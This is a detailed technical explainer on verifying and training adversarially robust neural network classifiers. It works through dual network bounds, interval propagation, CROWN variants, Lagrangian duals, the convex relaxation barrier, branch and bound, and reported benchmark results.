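The estimate relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has median 1. If C_1, …, C_n are independent standard Cauchy variables, the weighted sum

    v_1 C_1 + ⋯ + v_n C_n

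has the same distribution as ‖v‖_1 times a single standard Cauchy variable. The median of its absolute value is therefore ‖v‖_1. To estimate the norm, one draws r sets of Cauchy numbers, computes the weighted sum for each set and takes the median of the absolute values.

For example, let v = (3, −4), whose ℓ1 norm is 7. Three draws of (0.5, −2), (1, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.2) give weighted sums of 9.5, 5 and −6. The median absolute value is 6, so the estimate is 1 too low. More draws make large errors less likely.

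Random vectors take the place of the network's input. Each forward pass gives one weighted sum for every neuron, so r passes with r random vectors replace one pass per input coordinate. This requires the dual network to be linear, which is why the slope is fixed.

The charges for unstable neurons contain positive parts instead of absolute values, but the two are related:

    ℓ[ν]_+ = ½(ℓν − |ℓν|)

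The sum of ℓν over a layer's unstable neurons takes a single pass, and the sum of |ℓν| is another norm that random vectors can estimate. (The theorem in the paper scales stable neurons by u/(u − ℓ) and unstable ones by 0, which does not produce this sum. The factor should be ℓ for unstable neurons and 0 for the others.)

With r fixed, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of input coordinates and unstable neurons, instead of quadratically with the size of the network. In the network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, ten projections take about 100 million multiplications instead of up to 6 billion. Depth still adds computation because each layer needs its own random vectors, which have to pass through all later layers.

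Wong and colleagues report that, for Wong and Kolter's digit classifier, an epoch with ten projections took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti and used less than 700 MB of memory, where exact training had needed gigabytes. Test error was comparable to that of exact training. With 50 projections, they also trained much larger networks on CIFAR-10, where an epoch took 48 seconds for a network with 6,244 hidden units and 1,685 seconds for a residual network with 107,496. The larger network has 17 times as many units and took 35 times as long. If training time grew quadratically with the number of units, it would have taken about 300 times as long.

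The estimates are suitable for training but do not give certificates. If the median underestimates ‖ν̂_1‖_1, the calculation subtracts too little and J comes out too high. In the example with v = (3, −4), J would be too high by ε, which could turn a negative bound into a positive one. Such an error only adds noise to the training loss, but in verification it could lead to a network being certified as robust when it is not.

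Wong and colleagues therefore compute the exact bound after training. This takes less memory than training with the exact bound, because the computer doesn't have to store intermediate results for gradients. Where the exact bound is still impractical to compute, they suggest a different estimator, based on a geometric mean, whose bound holds with a chosen high probability, which makes the certificate probabilistic too.

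### Intervals first, then one backward pass

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues designed for training, uses IBP to compute ℓ and u for every hidden neuron, so it runs only the final backward pass, with one row per rival class. In the example this takes 48 million multiplications, 125 times fewer than the full dual calculation.

The method also suits convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPUs have no efficient operation for multiplying the matrices of two convolutions, so existing programs expanded at least one of them into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, which run poorly on GPUs. CROWN-IBP avoids this multiplication by starting from the small final layer and applying ordinary transposed convolutions to a few vectors.

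Zhang and colleagues compared total training times, in seconds, on a single RTX 2080 Ti. The last column is the dual network with 50 random projections:

    network                          IBP     CROWN-IBP    dual network
    MNIST, 2 small convolutions      245         371          1,708
    MNIST, 4 convolutions            364         954         35,518
    MNIST, 3 wide convolutions     1,032       3,649        160,794
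    CIFAR-10, 2 convolutions         734       1,148          2,372
    CIFAR-10, 4 convolutions       1,407       4,137         51,145

For the network with three wide convolutions, the dual network took almost 45 hours, CROWN-IBP about an hour and IBP 17 minutes. For the first CIFAR-10 network, the dual network took only about twice as long as CROWN-IBP. Some of the dual network's runs used smaller batches to fit into memory, which may have added to their times.

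In these runs, CROWN-IBP took between 1.5 and 3.5 times as long as IBP, though with ten classes one would expect it to take up to ten times as long. Zhang and colleagues say the difference is smaller because they compute the backward bound only while ε is rising to its final value, then continue with IBP alone, and because the extra work uses the graphics card more fully.

The computation needed for the backward pass still grows with the number of classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) removes this dependence during training with a technique called loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's only output. The backward pass then handles a single objective instead of one per rival class, and the total computation is of the same order as for IBP. In the example, it would fall from 48 million multiplications to about 12 million. According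 to the same paper, forward linear propagation takes as much computation as one ordinary pass per input dimension, so the hybrid takes less computation whenever a network has many more inputs than outputs.

### Timings from 2026

Programs that compute the same bound can differ widely in speed, so operation counts do not determine running time. In the CROWN-IBP benchmarks of *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), three implementations are on average about 6, 11 and 37 times slower than the fastest. But the ratios vary by network. On one of the slowest networks to analyse, two of the three are 1.3 and 3.4 times slower than the fastest, while on another network the largest ratio is 93.

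Even the full dual calculation takes little computation compared with tighter relaxations. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) try Wong and Kolter's method first and pass only the images it cannot certify to a verifier based on semidefinite programming, which replaces the linear program with a kind of convex problem that takes longer to solve. On a six-core processor, the semidefinite verifier took about 329 minutes per MNIST image for networks with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons.

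For a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, the dual network certified 82% of the images, so the semidefinite verifier, which takes 329 minutes per image, had to run on only the other 18%. This cut the average time to 59 minutes per image. Maleki and colleagues leave out the dual network's own running time because it is so much smaller. On a network trained with a different method, the dual network certified only 42% of the images, and the average was 191 minutes.

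## How tight is the bound, and what improves it?

J can fall below the true minimum margin because the lower slopes α are poorly chosen, the activation bounds ℓ and u are looser than necessary, or the triangles contain combinations of values that no input can produce. In the network worked by hand, J is 0.5 and the true minimum is 2, and a single slope causes the whole difference. Using interval bounds for that network's hidden neurons lowers J to 0.32. In the network with margin 3.5 − g − h, better slopes and activation bounds would not raise J, because the triangles alone put the bound 1 below the true minimum.

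Each of these losses has its own remedy:

    J with the fixed slope
      ≤ J with the best α                        gained by optimising α
      ≤ linear program with the tightest         gained by improving ℓ and u
        ℓ and u the relaxation can prove
      ≤ true minimum margin                      gained by another relaxation,

or by splitting neurons

### Choosing the lower slope

The margin in the worked example simplifies to 2h + 2, where h = max(r − s, 0) and r − s lies between −1 and 3. The lower line gives h ≥ α(r − s), whose worst case is at r − s = −1, so

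    J = 2 − 2α

    α = 3/4    Wong and Kolter's fixed slope     J = 0.5
    α = 1      CROWN's rule                      J = 0
    α = 0                                        J = 2, the true minimum

CROWN sets α = 1 to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU, but this gives the worst bound of the three. The area measures the error over the whole interval from −1 to 3, while J depends only on the error at the point where the relaxed margin is lowest.

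A slope of 0 is not always best either. For example, a network with a skip connection can compute max(r, 0) − r for r between −1 and 3. Its true minimum is 0, and the bound is −3(1 − α), which is exact at α = 1 but gives −3 at α = 0. The best slopes depend on the objective, so each rival class and each hidden neuron may need different ones.

Gradient ascent can find good slopes. In the worked example, the derivative of J with respect to α is −2. With a step size of 0.25, α moves from 0.75 to 0.25 and then stops at 0, its lower limit, while J rises from 0.5 to 1.5 to 2. In larger networks, automatic differentiation computes the derivatives for all the slopes at once. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop after any number of steps. Wang and colleagues credit this method, often called α-CROWN, to Xu and colleagues.

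Gradient ascent may miss the best slopes because J is not a concave function of α. (A concave function has no local peaks below its highest one.) The backward pass multiplies slopes from successive layers, and products cause the trouble. For example, let r lie between −1 and 1, feed max(r, 0) into a second neuron with bias −0.5, and let the second neuron's output be the margin. With activation bounds of −0.5 and 0.5 for the second neuron,

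    J = −0.5α_3 − α_2 α_3

where α_2 and α_3 are the slopes of the first and second neuron. J is 0 at (α_2, α_3) = (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 1). Halfway between these points a concave function would be at least −0.25, but J is −0.5.

### Optimising the multipliers instead

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) object to Wong and Kolter's formulation because the dual of a linear program is a concave maximisation, but rewriting it as a network with free slopes loses that concavity. They instead keep the multipliers as the variables.

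Their derivation starts from the exact problem and leaves the ReLU in place. It attaches one multiplier to each linear equation and another to each equation z = max(ẑ, 0), and then minimises the Lagrangian with every z and ẑ held between fixed limits. The minimisation separates into one small problem per variable. For a ReLU, it is enough to check ẑ at ℓ, u and 0. The same approach handles sigmoid and tanh activations, because a function of one variable is easy to minimise over an interval. (This is the method that Liu and colleagues call Duality in their survey.)

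Dvijotham and colleagues prove that keeping the real ReLU gives no tighter a bound than the triangle. For ReLU networks, the best value with the real ReLU equals the minimum of the linear program with triangles. The Lagrangian is linear in ẑ and z, so its minimum over the triangle lies at a corner, and every corner is on the ReLU's graph.

Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, reach the same best value with fewer variables. They cut the network into pieces, each containing one layer of ReLUs and the linear layer after it. Each pre-activation at a cut gets two copies, one per piece, and a multiplier ν penalises any disagreement between them. In the notation of the dual network, the resulting bound is

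    J(ν) = −Σ_i ν_{i+1}^T b_i − x^T ν̂_1 − ε‖ν̂_1‖_1 − Σ h
    with h = max{ 0, −ℓν, u(ν̂ − ν) } for an unstable neuron

Any stable neuron whose ν departs from the rule in Theorem 1 incurs a similar penalty. As before, ν̂_i is W_i^T ν_{i+1}, but the ν of a hidden neuron can now take any value. J(ν) is concave because each h is the maximum of several linear functions and appears in J with a minus sign.

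Theorem 1 gives one point on this concave surface for each α. In the worked example, the fixed slope corresponds to ν = −1.5 at the unstable neuron, and moving ν to 0 raises J from 0.5 to 2. Wong and Kolter's solution is a point on the same surface, so Bunel and colleagues can start their ascent from it. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a single backward pass as evaluating the dual at one suboptimal point.

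The two concave duals can give different bounds before they reach the best value. Bunel and colleagues prove that, for the same multipliers on the linear equations, their bound is at least as tight as the one from Dvijotham and colleagues. The older method has to find the multiplier on each ReLU equation by ascent, while the decomposition sets it directly to the best choice, W_i^T ν_{i+1}.

These methods all treat ℓ and u as fixed. Wang and colleagues also optimise these activation bounds, which is possible because each ℓ and u is the J of a smaller network with its own slopes. In a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 unstable neurons each, bounding the hidden neurons this way would need 12 million slopes. Wang and colleagues let the neurons of each layer share their slopes, which reduces the number to 12,000. The resulting bound can be tighter than the exact solution of the linear program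 if the program uses fixed activation bounds from a method that takes less compute.

### When intervals are tighter

The fixed-slope dual network can also give looser bounds than interval bound propagation. Take the first layer of the worked example with x = (0, 0) and ε = 1, so that r + s and r − s both range from −2 to 2, and consider the sum of the two ReLU outputs, g + h:

    true range            [0, 2]
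    dual network          [−1, 3]
    intervals             [0, 4]

The dual network gives a tighter upper limit than intervals do, because s cancels when the upper edges are added, but its lower limit is looser. The two lower lines have slope 1/2 and add up to r, which can be −1, although a sum of ReLU outputs is never negative. If the margin were g + h + 0.5, intervals would certify the input and the fixed-slope dual network would not. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives [0, 3], which is tighter than the range from either method.

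The effect can be large in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues (2019) verified an MNIST network that had been trained with interval bounds at ε = 0.3. The certified error was 10.68% with interval bounds and 97.77% with the dual bound, so the dual bound alone would have given almost no evidence that the network was robust.

Lyu and colleagues trace CROWN's poor results on such networks to badly chosen lines. They prove that with suitable lines, CROWN is never looser than intervals. For ReLUs, setting α = 0 at every unstable neuron is enough. The relaxed output then stays between 0 and u, the range that intervals use, whereas the fixed slope allows negative outputs. Backward substitution also tracks inputs that neurons share.

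This qualifies Wong and Kolter's conclusion that interval bounds are of little use for robust classification. They based it on random networks, where the intervals were hundreds of times too wide. Training a network with interval bounds produces weights that keep the intervals tight, and the fixed slope can then loosen the bound more than it tightens it.

### Random networks and trained ones

The random networks have only two inputs and two outputs, so Wong and Kolter could cover the perturbation set with a dense grid and plot nearly every reachable pair of outputs beside their relaxation. The relaxed region closely matched the true one at ε = 0.05. It became much looser as ε rose to 0.1 and 0.25, because a larger box makes more neurons unstable and their triangles bigger.

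Training on the bound reverses much of this. In Wong and Kolter's digit classifier, only a small share of the neurons in each hidden layer remained unstable, and about 90% of those in the last hidden layer were always off. Wong and Kolter also solved the linear program exactly. Its minimum was very close to J for this classifier, but much further from J for a random network and a normally trained one.

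The clearest figures come from a task of recognising human activities from smartphone sensors (HAR). Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons separately for each ε, and compared its certified error with the error under a one-step gradient attack:

    ε        certified error    error under attack    test error
    0.05         22.80%              22.20%              9.20%
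    0.1          37.09%              36.62%             15.74%
    0.25         64.47%              64.24%             47.66%
    0.5          67.86%              67.32%             47.08%
    1            81.80%              81.80%             81.80%

The true worst-case error lies between the certified error and the error under attack, which are never more than 0.6 percentage points apart. But a tight bound doesn't make a classifier useful. At ε = 1 all three errors are equal, as they would be for a network that gives the same answer to every input.

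This accuracy depends on how the network was trained. For a normally trained HAR network at ε = 0.05, the PGD error was 63.82% and the certified error was 81.56%, a gap of almost 18 points. The HAR networks also have only one hidden layer, so their activation bounds are exact and no looseness can build up from layer to layer.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues measured how much of the looseness would disappear if a verifier solved every linear program exactly. For each hidden neuron they solved one linear program for ℓ and one for u, layer by layer, and then used the resulting bounds to solve the programs for the margins. This gives the best bound available from relaxing each ReLU separately. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

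They compared it with Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 and with a mixed-integer solver, which represents the on/off state of each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1. The mixed-integer solver is exact if it finishes, but they stopped it after an hour. It then leaves some images undecided, so it gives a range for the true worst-case error. These are the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as percentages of the test set:

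    training        ε       PGD      mixed-integer     exact linear    dual
                            attack   solver            programs        network
    normal          0.02    10.06    10.16 to 13.48    26.41           35.11
    normal          0.03    20.37    20.43 to 48.67    65.70           75.85
    adversarial     0.03     4.17     4.18 to 5.78     10.04           13.40
    adversarial     0.1     15.86    16.25 to 34.37    61.59           71.34
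    dual network    0.1     13.39    14.45             17.24           18.32
    dual network    0.3     57.29    59.85             60.17           66.85

Adversarial training here means training on examples found by PGD. "Dual network" in the first column means training on Wong and Kolter's bound.

For the normally trained network at ε = 0.02, the dual network fails to certify 35.11% of the images, but at most 13.48% can be misclassified within the box, a gap of at least 21.6 percentage points. Solving all the linear programs exactly removes 8.7 of those points. The remaining 12.9 or more come from relaxing the ReLUs to triangles, and no choice of slopes or multipliers can remove them.

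The pattern is different for the networks trained on the dual bound. The mixed-integer solver finished on all of them, so the true error is known. At ε = 0.3, the dual network's certified error is 7 points too high. The exact linear programs reduce that excess to 0.32 points, so the slopes and activation bounds account for nearly all the looseness. Salman and colleagues consider this improvement less useful because the network already misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images.

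They also searched for the largest ε they could certify, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks, PGD found adversarial examples only at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The factor was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained on the dual bound, and between 1.5 and 2 for the CIFAR-10 networks. Solving the linear programs exactly narrowed these gaps only slightly. Part of each gap may arise because PGD can miss closer adversarial examples.

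Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately over its own interval, including interval bound propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the dual network. It also applies to the duals of Dvijotham and colleagues and of Bunel and colleagues, because their best value is the linear program's minimum. A verifier gets closer to the barrier by optimising the slopes for the hidden neurons as well as the margin, as Wang and colleagues do, but it cannot cross the barrier without splitting neurons.

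The barrier applies only to some convex relaxations. The smallest convex set containing all real runs of a network would give the exact minimum margin, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. But that hull is hard to describe because it depends on how neurons vary together.

Despite the barrier, people can still train networks for which a loose method works well. Salman and colleagues cite networks trained with interval bounds as an example. The theorems cover many activation functions besides ReLUs, but the measurements come from ReLU networks on two small image datasets, and the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

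### Relaxing several neurons together

In the network with margin 3.5 − g − h, every real run satisfies g + h ≤ 2. Adding this constraint to the linear program would raise its bound from 0.5 to 1.5, the true minimum. Multi-neuron relaxations add such constraints on small groups of neurons. A complete description can require exponentially many constraints, so practical methods such as kPoly, OptC2V and PRIMA cover only some groups or use only some of the constraints.

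Semidefinite relaxations take a different route. The ReLU is equivalent to three conditions:

    z ≥ 0,    z ≥ ẑ,    z(z − ẑ) = 0

The last condition contains products of variables. The relaxation replaces each product with an entry of a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of real products would be. The matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, so the relaxation can capture how they vary together. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, which makes the problem slow to solve. The relaxation is also not always tighter than the linear program. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron.

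### Splitting neurons

Exact verifiers remove the triangles one at a time. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle. If the lower bound on the margin is positive in both cases, the verifier has a certificate. Otherwise, it splits another neuron in any case that failed.

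This certifies the two-input network that defeated the linear program, where the true class's score is 2.5 and the bound on the margin was −0.5. Splitting the first neuron gives

    r + s ≤ 0    g = 0, h ≤ 2                       margin ≥ 0.5
    r + s ≥ 0    g = r + s, h ≤ (r − s + 2)/2       margin ≥ −0.5

The case r + s ≥ 0 still fails, so the verifier splits the second neuron there:

    r + s ≥ 0, r − s ≥ 0    g + h = 2r              margin ≥ 0.5
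    r + s ≥ 0, r − s ≤ 0    g + h = r + s           margin ≥ 0.5

The three successful cases cover the whole box, and 0.5 is the exact minimum.

In this example, the verifier needed only the new states of the neurons. In general it should also use the inequality that defines each case, such as r + s ≥ 0, which the plain backward pass ignores. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes it into account through the multipliers β. With the signs of the dual network, the backward rules for split neurons become

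    split on (ẑ ≥ 0)     ν = ν̂ + β
    split off (ẑ ≤ 0)    ν = −β

At β = 0, these are the ordinary rules for stable neurons. For fixed slopes, the bound is concave in β. Wang and colleagues prove that the bound with the best α and β equals the minimum of the linear program with the split constraints, when both use the same activation bounds.

The β multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that no input satisfies. Branch and bound can produce contradictory combinations of states, which leave the linear program with no solution. Its dual is then unbounded, so ascent on β can raise J without limit and the verifier can discard the case. CROWN alone cannot detect such contradictions, so a verifier built on it may split every neuron and still need a linear programming solver to finish.

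The main advantage over a linear programming solver is speed, since a GPU can run backward passes for many cases at once. Wang and colleagues tested 100 properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour for each:

    method                            average time    cases examined    timeouts
    branch and bound with a
      linear programming solver       2,368 s           1,021             36%
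    CROWN-type bounds on a GPU,
      ignoring split constraints        695 s         119,523             17%
    β-CROWN                             118 s         208,018              3%

The linear programming method took over two seconds per case, while β-CROWN took less than a thousandth of a second. β-CROWN examined about 200 times as many cases and still finished 20 times faster on average. Part of its lead comes from De Palma and colleagues' better rule for choosing which neuron to split. They use a quick score to find a few candidates, then compute fast dual bounds to see which split would help most. With an older rule, β-CROWN took 226 seconds and timed out on 6% of the properties.

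If the search stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN in this way on adversarially trained networks that others had tested with semidefinite and multi-neuron relaxations. The table gives the percentage of the first 200 test images that each method certified for three of the seven networks. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, found with PGD.

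    network              CROWN    semidefinite    PRIMA    β-CROWN    limit
    MNIST, ε = 0.3         1.0        43.4         44.5      70.5      76.5
    CIFAR-10, larger      21.5        32.8         38.0      46.5      65.0
    CIFAR-10, smaller     23.5        39.6         37.5      41.5      53.0

The CIFAR-10 networks use ε = 2/255. For the MNIST network, β-CROWN took 21 seconds per image, PRIMA 136 seconds and the semidefinite method more than 20 hours. A fast relaxation with many splits therefore did better than a tight relaxation with none, even though the barrier still limits each bound. A gap remained on the larger CIFAR-10 network, where the attack failed on 18.5% of the images but the verifier could not prove them robust.

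### Where verification stands in 2026

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised slopes with β multipliers and branch and bound, won the international verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and solved the most problems. Its backward pass is the recursion of Theorem 1 with free slopes and the extra terms for split neurons, so Wong and Kolter's construction is one part of a larger search.

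The same design remained standard five years later. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that current verifiers combine specialised convex relaxations with branch and bound on hardware accelerators, but still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. These networks withstand the attacks used to train them, but their unstable neurons leave too many cases to search.

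Despite progress in verification, networks therefore still need to be trained with certification in mind. De Palma notes that the most successful recent training methods combine adversarial examples with bounds from convex relaxations, and use branch and bound for the final proof. The bound used in training no longer has to certify the network by itself.

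## How does it bound the training loss, and how well do networks trained on it do?

Adversarial training minimises the loss at inputs found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the adversarial loss. Wong and Kolter instead minimise an upper bound, which their Theorem 2 gives in terms of the dual network's margin bounds.

### From margin bounds to a loss bound

The theorem needs a loss function L with two properties:

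1. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the loss unchanged.
2. Raising a rival's score while the true class's score stays fixed never lowers the loss.

Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one) have both properties. The squared distance between the scores and a target vector has neither, because it changes when all scores shift by the same amount and falls when a rival class's score rises towards its target.

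For an input in the perturbation set, let m be the vector of margins, with one entry ẑ_{y*} − ẑ_i for each class i and hence a zero for the true class. Let J be the vector of the dual network's lower bounds on these margins, also with a zero for the true class. Then

    L(ẑ, y*) = L(ẑ − ẑ_{y*}, y*)      first property
             = L(−m, y*)              definition of m
             ≤ L(−J, y*)              second property, since −m ≤ −J

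The first line subtracts ẑ_{y*} from every score. The last expression is the same for every input in the box, so it is at least the largest loss in the box. To compute it, one runs the dual network once per rival class, negates the bounds and feeds them to the ordinary loss function in place of the scores.

In the worked example, the output is the margin between two classes, for which cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The margins found earlier give

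                               margin      loss
    at the input x               4         0.018
    true worst case              2         0.127
    dual network                 0.5       0.474
    intervals                   −2         2.127

With more than two classes, the theorem's loss bound can be loose even when every margin bound is exact, because the worst inputs for different rival classes may differ. Suppose two margins are 1 + r and 1 − r, with r between −1 and 1. Each can fall to 0, so the loss bound is ln 3, or 1.10. But when one margin is 0 the other is 2, so the true worst loss is 0.76.

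With the zero-one loss, the bound is 0 if all of J's entries for rival classes are positive, and 1 otherwise. Its average over the test set is the certified error. The gradient of this average with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere, so training uses cross-entropy instead.

### Differentiating the bound

J consists of products, sums, absolute values and positive parts, so automatic differentiation can compute its gradient with respect to the weights. The activation bounds ℓ and u also depend on the weights, so the gradient has to include that dependence.

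For example, add a bias b to the unstable neuron in the worked example. Its bounds become −1 + b and 3 + b, its slope becomes (3 + b)/4, and for small b

    J = 2 + 2 · (3 + b)/4 · (b − 1) = 0.5 + b + b²/2

The derivative at b = 0 is 1. Treating ℓ and u as constants would have kept the slope at 3/4 and given a derivative of 1.5. Training therefore differentiates through Algorithm 1 as well as the final backward pass.

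Training can still fail if ε is large from the start. A ten-class network that gives every class the same score has a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, at any ε. If the initial bound is far above this, training can lower the loss more easily by shrinking the weights than by learning to tell the classes apart. With a small ε, few neurons are unstable and J is close to the ordinary margin, so the gradient resembles that of ordinary training.

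Wong and Kolter found that some random initialisations of their digit classifier did not converge at ε = 0.1. They all converged when ε started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs. IBP relies even more on such a schedule, because its bounds are very loose on an untrained network. Zhang and colleagues report that training on interval bounds alone often diverges. The usual remedy is to raise ε slowly and mix in the ordinary loss.

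### Certificates and detection at test time

A certificate for a test image normally requires its true label. A deployed classifier doesn't have the label, but it can run the same calculation with its predicted class instead.

If J is positive for every rival of the class predicted for an input x, then every input within ε of x gets the same prediction. This includes any image x′ that could have been altered by at most ε to produce x. So x cannot be an adversarial version of an image that the network classifies correctly. A system that flags every input without such a certificate therefore catches all adversarial examples within ε of the original image. It also raises false alarms, and it does not protect images that the network already misclassifies.

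The detector's false alarm rate depends on how the network was trained. Wong and Kolter's digit classifier has a clean error (the error on unaltered test images) of 1.80% and a certified error of 5.82%. The detector would therefore flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered images, depending on how many misclassified ones it flags. An ordinarily trained network of the same design has a certified error of 100% at this ε, so the detector would flag every image the network classifies correctly.

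For correctly classified digits, the largest certifiable ε was around 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.1 after training on the bound with ε = 0.1.

### The first results

Wong and Kolter first tested the bound on a problem small enough to plot, with 12 randomly labeled points in a square, spaced so that boxes with ε = 0.08 around them did not overlap. A network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on the bound, provably classified every box correctly. With ordinary training, the network made two different predictions within some boxes.

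Their main results at ε = 0.1 were

    dataset           training        clean     PGD       certified
                                      error     error     error
    MNIST             ordinary         1.07%    81.68%    100%
    MNIST             dual bound       1.80%     4.11%      5.82%
    Fashion-MNIST     ordinary         9.36%    81.85%    100%
    Fashion-MNIST     dual bound      21.73%    31.63%     34.53%

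The main drawback of training on the bound is higher clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as the MNIST digits.

The only other certified error for MNIST at the time was 35%, from a semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues developed concurrently for networks with one hidden layer. On those smaller networks, training on the dual bound gave a lower certified error but a higher clean error.

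### Larger networks and cascades

With random projections, Wong and colleagues could train larger networks in 2018. Their best single networks had these errors:

                               clean error    certified error
    MNIST, ε = 0.1                1.08%            3.67%
    MNIST, ε = 0.3               14.87%           43.10%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255          31.72%           46.11%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255          71.33%           78.22%

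Dvijotham and colleagues had achieved the best earlier certified error for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 80%. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the original small architecture, trained without projections, now reached 4.48% instead of 5.82%, so part of the improvement did not come from network size.

At the larger values of ε, bigger networks did not reliably lower the certified error. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the certified error was 43.10% for the small network and 45.66% for the large one. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, it was 79.25% for the small network and 83.43% for the large one.

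Wong and colleagues also trained cascades, or sequences of networks. Each network after the first trains only on the examples that the earlier ones cannot certify. At test time, an image goes through the networks in order until one can certify its prediction. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the reported certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised the clean error from 31.72% to 35.93%. A cascade of small networks had a certified error and a clean error of 39.35% each.

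The cascade's figure of 36.41% is not an upper limit on its error under attack, unlike the figures for single networks. If the first network certifies an image, it gives the same class to every input in that image's box. But an altered image has its own box, part of which lies outside the original one, and the first network may fail to certify it. The altered image would then move on to a later network, which may choose a different class.

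### Intervals overtake the dual network

Training on interval bounds soon gave much lower certified errors at large ε. CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with one backward pass, compares with the best single networks trained on the dual bound as follows:

                               dual network    CROWN-IBP
    MNIST, ε = 0.3                43.10%          7.02%
    CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255           46.11%         46.03%
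    CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255           78.22%         66.94%

Most of the gain on MNIST came from the intervals, since IBP alone already reached 8.55%. But on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, IBP alone had a certified error of 55.88%, almost ten points worse than the dual network. The advantage of training with looser bounds therefore depends on ε.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations over-regularise the network at large ε, keeping its weights too small to fit the data. J contains the term −ε‖ν̂_1‖_1, and for a network with one hidden layer, ν̂_1 is a product of the two weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between them. Training on J therefore penalises large weights in proportion to ε. Wong and colleagues had already noticed over-regularisation in their trained networks, where many filters had become exactly zero, leaving much of the networks' capacity unused.

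Zhang and colleagues tested the conjecture on a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. They tracked the norm of the second convolutional layer, meaning the most that any of its outputs can change when each input changes by at most 1. The norm kept growing with CROWN-IBP but not with the dual bound, where it fell slightly from about ε = 0.2 while the certified error rose.

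This shows that the weights stay small, but a penalty on weights cannot by itself explain why intervals do better, because intervals penalise weights at least as heavily. For example, a linear network that computes r + s and r − s and adds them outputs 2r, so the dual network subtracts 2ε from its lower bound. Intervals subtract 2ε for each of the two intermediate values, or 4ε in total.

### Tighter bounds are harder to optimise

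*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five relaxations, using each for both training and certification. The table gives the results for a convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Accuracies reported in this paper and the later ones below are converted to errors. Tightness is the area under the curve of the certified share of images against ε, measured on an ordinarily trained network.

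    relaxation                              tightness    certified error
    intervals                                 0.73            13.2%
    hBox                                      1.76            16.3%
    CROWN with interval bounds                2.15            24.6%
    DeepZ (same bound as dual network)        3.00            30.2%
    CROWN                                     3.36            29.8%

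hBox carries linear functions through linear layers and stable neurons, and uses intervals only for the outputs of unstable neurons. It is never looser than intervals, so any weights that intervals certify on an image, hBox certifies too. The best possible weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best for intervals. Since training with hBox still gave a worse result, the optimiser must have failed to find those weights.

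This argument does not directly apply to the fixed-slope dual network. Its bound can be looser than interval bounds, so part of its deficit could come from the bound itself.

Jovanović and colleagues trace the optimiser's difficulties to two properties of the loss surface. The first is discontinuity. In one of their examples, an input r lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes max(r + w, 0) + 1 with a trainable number w. For w between −1 and 1 the true minimum of the output is 1, and the lower bounds are

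    intervals         1
    dual network      (1 + w²)/2
    CROWN             1 if w ≤ 0,  w if w > 0

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, because its rule for the lower slope switches from 0 to 1 there. Just to the right of the jump, the gradient points towards a larger w and doesn't reflect the much better bound immediately to the left.

The dual network's bound changes continuously when a neuron becomes stable, because its slope u/(u − ℓ) tends to 1 as ℓ approaches zero and to 0 as u approaches zero. Jovanović and colleagues prove this continuity in general for DeepZ and attribute its poor results to the second property, which they call sensitivity.

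Sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur when the bound is written as a ratio of polynomials in δ, the amount by which the first layer's weights are shifted along a gradient. For intervals it is 1, so the bound is piecewise linear. For the dual network with two hidden layers of M neurons, it can be as high as 6M², or 60,000 for M = 100, and each further hidden layer multiplies this limit by 3M. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck, but these figures are upper limits on the degree, and the actual surface may be much simpler.

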